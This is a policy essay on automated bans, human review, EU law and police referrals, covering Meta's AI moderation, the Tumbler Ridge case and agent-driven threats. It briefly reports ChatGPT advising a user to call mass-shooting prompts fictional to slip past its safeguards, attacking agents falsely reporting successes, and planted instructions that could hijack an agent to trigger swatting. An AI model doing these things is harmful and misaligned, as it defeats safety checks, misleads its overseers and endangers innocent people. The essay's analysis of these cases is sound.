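Anthropic's totals do not show how many bans software imposed alone, how many a person confirmed, or how many appeals a person read. According to its help page, the Safeguards team can investigate further if a user appeals, but replies are taking longer than normal.

People could feasibly read every appeal. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or six months of work for about 64 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes may be too short for appeals about agents, though, since a long run can take an hour to read.

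### Complaints about Meta's automated bans

Meta has gone further than most companies in letting AI decide appeals as well as bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in March that AI would do more of both, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition that asks Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

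One of the people affected was Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its staff directly, without success until *The New York Times* intervened. Such an accusation can damage someone's reputation even after the company restores the account, and an estimate of lost business would not include that damage.

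Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also points out that its older tools banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about, so those cases are weak evidence against the new ones. But Meta's comparison is hard to judge without knowing how often its staff were wrong. If staff were wrong in 5% of cases, the new tools would be wrong in about 4.4%, and could still make more mistakes in total if they handled more cases.

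Meta takes so many enforcement actions that even a low error rate matters. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles figures that companies reported under EU law. In the second half of 2025, Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and 96% precision for its automated moderation. If that precision applied to every action, about seven million were mistakes. Many of these probably involved fake accounts or single posts, so far fewer people would have lost a real account.

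Software can also mistake a customer's agent for an intruder. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Joe Thomas, a countertop maker, let an agent built on Meta's own Muse model run his business's Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker and disabled the pages for about a week. The system had correctly detected that someone other than Thomas was using the pages but failed to detect that he had allowed it.

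Thomas claims to have lost at least $25,000 of work and is suing for $75,000. With W at $25,000 and D at $5,000, software would need 83% confidence to impose the penalty. It might have been better to pause new posts and ask Thomas to confirm that the agent was his. The question would have to reach him through a channel where the agent could not answer for him, because it also handles his email.

Thomas got his pages back after the office of Senator Tim Scott got involved. By then, his agent had contacted regulators, lawyers, journalists and the FBI, and it later filed the lawsuit. If other people's agents do the same, providers will receive many more appeals, including long and persistent ones from people who did break the rules. Providers that hire only enough reviewers for today's appeals may soon need more.

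### What EU law requires

Two EU laws limit how far companies can automate enforcement decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from some decisions made entirely by software, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online services moderate content and handle complaints.

#### GDPR Article 22

Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that Article 22 applies when software alone makes a decision about a person that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 is a prohibition, so companies have to follow it even if nobody complains. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention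 and contest the decision.

The GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU and handles their personal data, wherever the company is based. Refusing one request or imposing a short pause would rarely affect someone significantly, but a ban that ends a freelancer's income might well. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a large business that loses its account probably cannot rely on it.

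A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person is involved. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency whose software scores how likely people are to pay their debts. Legiscope, a compliance vendor, says the ruling covers scores that play a determining role in another company's decision about a contract. It adds that a nominal human sign-off doesn't show meaningful involvement. It suggests asking whether the person assesses the case independently and has the power to reach a different result. A provider whose reviewers approve every ban in 20 seconds would have trouble showing either.

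Even a decision about a small sum can cause a legal dispute. In another case before the Court of Justice of the EU, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The contract was worth €10 a month, less than many AI subscriptions cost. An Austrian court found that the credit agency had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved.

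#### DSA Articles 17 and 20

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they restrict content or an account because of what the user posted or stored. Trujillo and colleagues note that the statement of reasons must disclose any use of automated means.

Article 20 covers appeals on online platforms, the hosting services that make users' content available to the public. Small companies are mostly exempt. The text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to reverse mistaken decisions without undue delay and to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints. The DSA lets software impose a ban, but software may not decide the appeal alone.

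Article 21 of the DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body, free or for a nominal fee, although the body's decision does not bind the platform. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so they may have had this option when Meta told them it would not review their case again.

Early results suggest that outside review is worthwhile. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). That rate is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong in general, since the cases came from people who felt strongly enough to complain. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* also notes that some users won because the platform never sent the content for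 review.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of the user's activity, their severity and, where possible, the user's intent. This would be sensible for agents too, because twenty harmful runs mean something different in an account with 20,000 runs a day than in one with 25. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, which could help if agents flood the appeals system.

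#### Which AI services the DSA covers

Lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly for services that carry other people's content, so AI products fit it awkwardly. A chatbot that stores prompts and lets users publish custom versions arguably hosts content. An agent that works privately inside a company's software publishes nothing on the provider's platform, so Article 20 probably does not cover an appeal by the agent's owner.

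Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of the Claude.ai website as covered by the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services, including ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, but not OpenAI's API or Codex, which carry much of the agent traffic.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine". By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service creates for public security, fundamental rights and minors, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, and that the status of the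 chat function is unsettled. The designation may not give banned users any new right to a human review, because being a search engine does not in itself bring a service under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act.

### What companies disclose about automated decisions

OpenAI has explained its process in more detail than Anthropic. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, describes software that counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the account after repeated misuse. People typically reviewed the individual violations, and a person read each appeal. Software could therefore decide to close an account, but mostly based on people's findings. When software flagged a file as suspected child sexual abuse material, it removed the file until a moderator had looked at it, which is much like pausing a run before deciding on a ban.

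Later documents are less specific. The 2025 cover letter mentions human oversight only to say that it supplements OpenAI's automated systems. It also says that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension totals can't show how many people lost access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users of a penalty and "may" reassess it if they appeal. That page is for users worldwide, and the DSA requires more where Articles 17 and 20 apply.

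Anthropic's DSA overview describes classifiers that detect violations and enforce the company's rules in real time. It also mentions action against accounts, but not how often a person confirms a ban before it takes effect.

Mandatory reporting may not settle such questions. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues compared eight social media platforms' summary reports with a public EU database of 630 million individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

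The accuracy figures in the summaries are also hard to interpret. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for its automated moderation of users' content but 99.96% for advertisements. Facebook's recall was 52%, and X's was almost 99%. Differences this large probably reflect how each company calculated the figure more than how well its software works. AI companies could avoid this confusion by reporting, for each type of penalty, how many software imposed alone, how many a person reviewed first, and the error rate in a random sample.

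## Decisions that people still make, and police referrals

A provider can restore an account it banned by mistake, but it cannot undo a visit from the police, and it cannot easily retract a public accusation that a government ordered a cyberattack. Police referrals and public accusations affect people outside the provider's service, who may have no way to appeal.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

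OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI vice president O’Leary (2026) described how the company had handled the case. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to staff, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral.

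Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* recounts press reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account after its user described scenarios involving gun violence. Some wanted to call the police, but company leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's article critical of OpenAI. British Columbia makes a stronger allegation in a lawsuit, that the review team recommended a police referral and leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested this claim.

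After the attack, once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to the police. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed the account.

### Why human review was not enough

People reviewed this case, so a rule requiring human review would not have changed the outcome. It depended instead on the threshold they applied, the context they had, their authority to act and the missing link to the second account.

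The attack came so long after the ban that the danger in June 2025 may not have been imminent, even in hindsight. Staff could have applied the threshold correctly and still failed to prevent the shooting. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the June account today, it would refer the account to police.

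In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, she dated the work on these criteria to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably started to loosen the threshold before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old threshold. A provider that changes its threshold for violence should reopen such cases, which its staff have already identified and read.

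Reviewers also lacked context. They could read what she typed, but police are better placed to find out whether someone owns a gun or has threatened people before. Police have no reason to check unless someone alerts them. The Canadian Press cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised her to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards. A reviewer who sees one such prompt could easily mistake its author for a novelist.

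OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company uses these figures to defend the chatbot, but so many refusals would also be a strong lead for an investigator. The totals may cover both accounts, so they don't show how much the reviewers could have seen in June 2025.

If British Columbia's allegation is correct, the people who had read the conversations had no authority to act on their judgement. Leaders may have good reasons to overrule reviewers, but they should read the evidence first and record why they disagree. A provider could also send such disagreements to an outside expert, so a manager worried about bad publicity does not have the final word.

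The ban made the danger harder to follow because it ended the activity OpenAI was watching but did not stop her from using ChatGPT. After updates in autumn 2025, she complained about the chatbot's newer versions, presumably from the second account. If OpenAI had linked the accounts, reviewers would have known that someone banned over violent content had returned and was again triggering safety responses. According to OpenAI, she then announced that she would switch to other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. Another provider would have had to assess her without knowing this history.

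O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

### Lawsuits and legislation

Victims and their families have also sued OpenAI in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims at 37. British Columbia filed its own suit in September. The province seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

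OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' claims. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replies that the United States is where OpenAI decided not to report.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denies having the same "special duty to warn" as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI's new criteria are broader than that duty because they can cover a user who names no target. Even if a court imposed the duty on OpenAI, it might not apply to such a user.

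Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town last spring for not alerting the police, but the company fought to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. Once the logs are out, outsiders should be able to judge much of the evidence for themselves.

Van Dort explains that US and Canadian laws allow a provider to report a threat but do not require it to. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from giving customers' messages to the government. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". That wording fits an imminent attack better than a vague threat, so a company with looser criteria for reporting could come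 close to the legal limit. However, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The EU is stricter. Van Dort points to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which requires services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a serious threat to life or safety. It is not settled how far the Act covers private chatbot conversations.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and create crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, and its attorney general, Sharma, has since asked for a change to the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)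 lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. Protection from searches would matter even more if a law forced providers to give private conversations to the police.

### How readily to call the police

The argument for broader referral is that a missed attack can kill many people, while police can often rule out a threat with a few questions. But broader referral could also bring many innocent people under police suspicion. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and if OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of 500 million users each year, that would be 5,000 people. Van Dort notes that an unexpected police visit can frighten someone and escalate into serious harm.

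Referring more cases to police also requires staff to read more private conversations. OpenAI already faces a proposed class action in which two users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may stop asking for help if they expect ChatGPT to report them.

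The rule for automatic penalties can be adapted to this decision. Let p be the chance that a person will carry out an attack, W the harm of reporting an innocent person, D the harm of the attack and q the chance that a referral would prevent it. Calling the police is better when:

p > W / (W + qD)

Suppose W is $50,000, D is $100 million and q is 10%. The provider should call the police if the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%. At that threshold, it would report about 199 innocent people for each attacker. The figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of either harm, but the example shows why requiring near certainty would be too strict.

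The value of q depends partly on how busy the police are. If too many referrals cut q from 10% to 1%, the threshold would rise to nearly 5%. If one officer spends eight hours on each referral, the queue formula used earlier for investigators gives an average wait of four working days when the officer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 working days at 95%. The longer wait could give an attack time to happen.

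Van Dort proposes a national tipline where experts would decide which threats to pass to the police. This would give difficult cases to people with relevant training and spare providers some of the responsibility. But she suggests that providers could be required to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. If the hypothetical provider from earlier sections reported every flag, it would send the tipline about 10,000 false alarms a day. The tipline would work better if the provider's staff filtered out the obvious mistakes first.

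### Child-abuse reports

Van Dort models the tipline on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Providers that know of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to police in the US and abroad.

Software can do most of the detection because much of the material is already known. It computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026:

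| How Anthropic classified the report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known hash | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child and similar cases | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not in the published breakdown | 254 | 1.7% |

A hash match relies on a judgement someone has already made about the image, so nobody has to guess what the user intends to do next. A report about planned violence is more like the 193 cases of grooming or imminent risk, which averaged about one a day. People can read that many reports closely, but not the thousands that a broad rule on violence might produce.

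Anthropic alone averaged 83 reports a day. Recipients can use hashes to group copies of the same image and put new images first, since these may show a child who is still in danger. They have no equivalent shortcut for threats, because each one is worded differently and someone has to look into the person who made it. NCMEC's reports contain the full flagged communication, any identifying details about the person and the account's location. Threat reports would need the same information, plus why the provider thought the threat was real and how soon it expected an attack.

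Neither Anthropic's totals nor O'Leary's letter shows how many reports helped the police. If recipients told providers which reports they used, providers could adjust their thresholds for reporting. Without this feedback, a provider may keep sending reports that nobody has time to read.

The child-abuse law allows fines of up to $850,000 for large providers but does not require them to search for material. A similar law on violence could lead providers to report doubtful cases to avoid fines, or to monitor less so that they discover fewer threats.

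### Warning victims and naming states

Companies can warn the victim of a cyberattack on much weaker evidence than they would need to report a suspect. A mistaken warning may waste a day of a security team's time, but nobody is wrongly accused. If checking a warning costs $5,000 and an early warning would save $500,000, the warning is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above about 1%.

Investigators don't have to confirm an intrusion before warning a target. Anthropic validated only a handful of intrusions in the GTG-1002 campaign, but all of the roughly 30 targets had reason to check their systems. Software could send a short warning as soon as it finds an organisation's systems on a target list. The warning should distinguish between an attempt and a confirmed theft, since the attacking agents sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened. A person should check the contact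 details, because an intruder may be reading the victim's email.

Naming a state as the attacker requires much stronger evidence and is seldom as urgent. A false accusation could damage relations between governments and would help the real attacker. Outsiders also can't easily check an attribution, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed. Investigators can share technical indicators with victims straight away and spend weeks working out who gave the orders. Before a company names a state, someone who did not work on the case should look for other explanations of the evidence, such as a criminal group imitating government hackers.

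### Which decisions require a person

Human judgement should be compulsory when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the evidence is inconclusive. It is especially important when the decision depends on a person's intentions, or when police or the public will rely on a finding they cannot check.

| Decision | What it depends on | What software can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Report a known child-abuse image | A match with a confirmed image | Detect it and prepare the report |
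| Report a suspected new image | A classifier's estimate | Block the file until a person checks it |
| Warn a possible victim | Signs that someone targeted them | Send a limited warning |
| Report a threat of violence | A prediction about a person | Find related activity and alert a reviewer |
| Name a state | Indirect evidence of who gave the orders | Collect and compare the evidence |

Human review is pointless if reviewers approve cases without examining them, but it must not delay an urgent report. A provider therefore needs someone with the authority to call the police at any hour.

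### When an agent leaves little conversation

In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers read a user's violent conversations but did not identify a credible and imminent plan. Agent activity, by contrast, can show detailed preparation but almost nothing about its purpose.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out where a woman lives, when she leaves work and which car she drives, and to update the information every morning. The transcript contains a target and timing but no threat. The user could be a stalker, a private investigator or someone serving court papers. OpenAI's newer criteria allow for conversations that leave out the target, means and timing. For agents, providers also need criteria for cases where those details are present but the user has expressed no violent intent.

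Investigators would need to look at the user's other runs and linked accounts. Earlier searches for the same woman's new address, made after she had blocked the user, would be much more worrying than a list of 50 people who all had to receive court papers. If the agent was also trying to buy a tracking device, the provider could pause the run while a person investigated. The user could still act without the agent, so the pause should not delay a decision about calling the police.

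Before reporting anyone, investigators also have to consider whether the account's owner was in control. Someone else may have stolen the owner's key or hijacked the agent. An attacker could plant instructions that make an innocent person's agent research weapons and a nearby school, hoping the provider will send the police. This would be a new form of swatting, the practice of making a false emergency report to bring armed police to someone's home.

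Many agents also run inside a business customer's software, so the provider may know which company pays for the account but not who gave the instruction. The company may be able to identify the user and explain the task within minutes. If the danger could be immediate, the provider should call the police without waiting to hear from the company, and tell them that the account holder may not be the person they are looking for.
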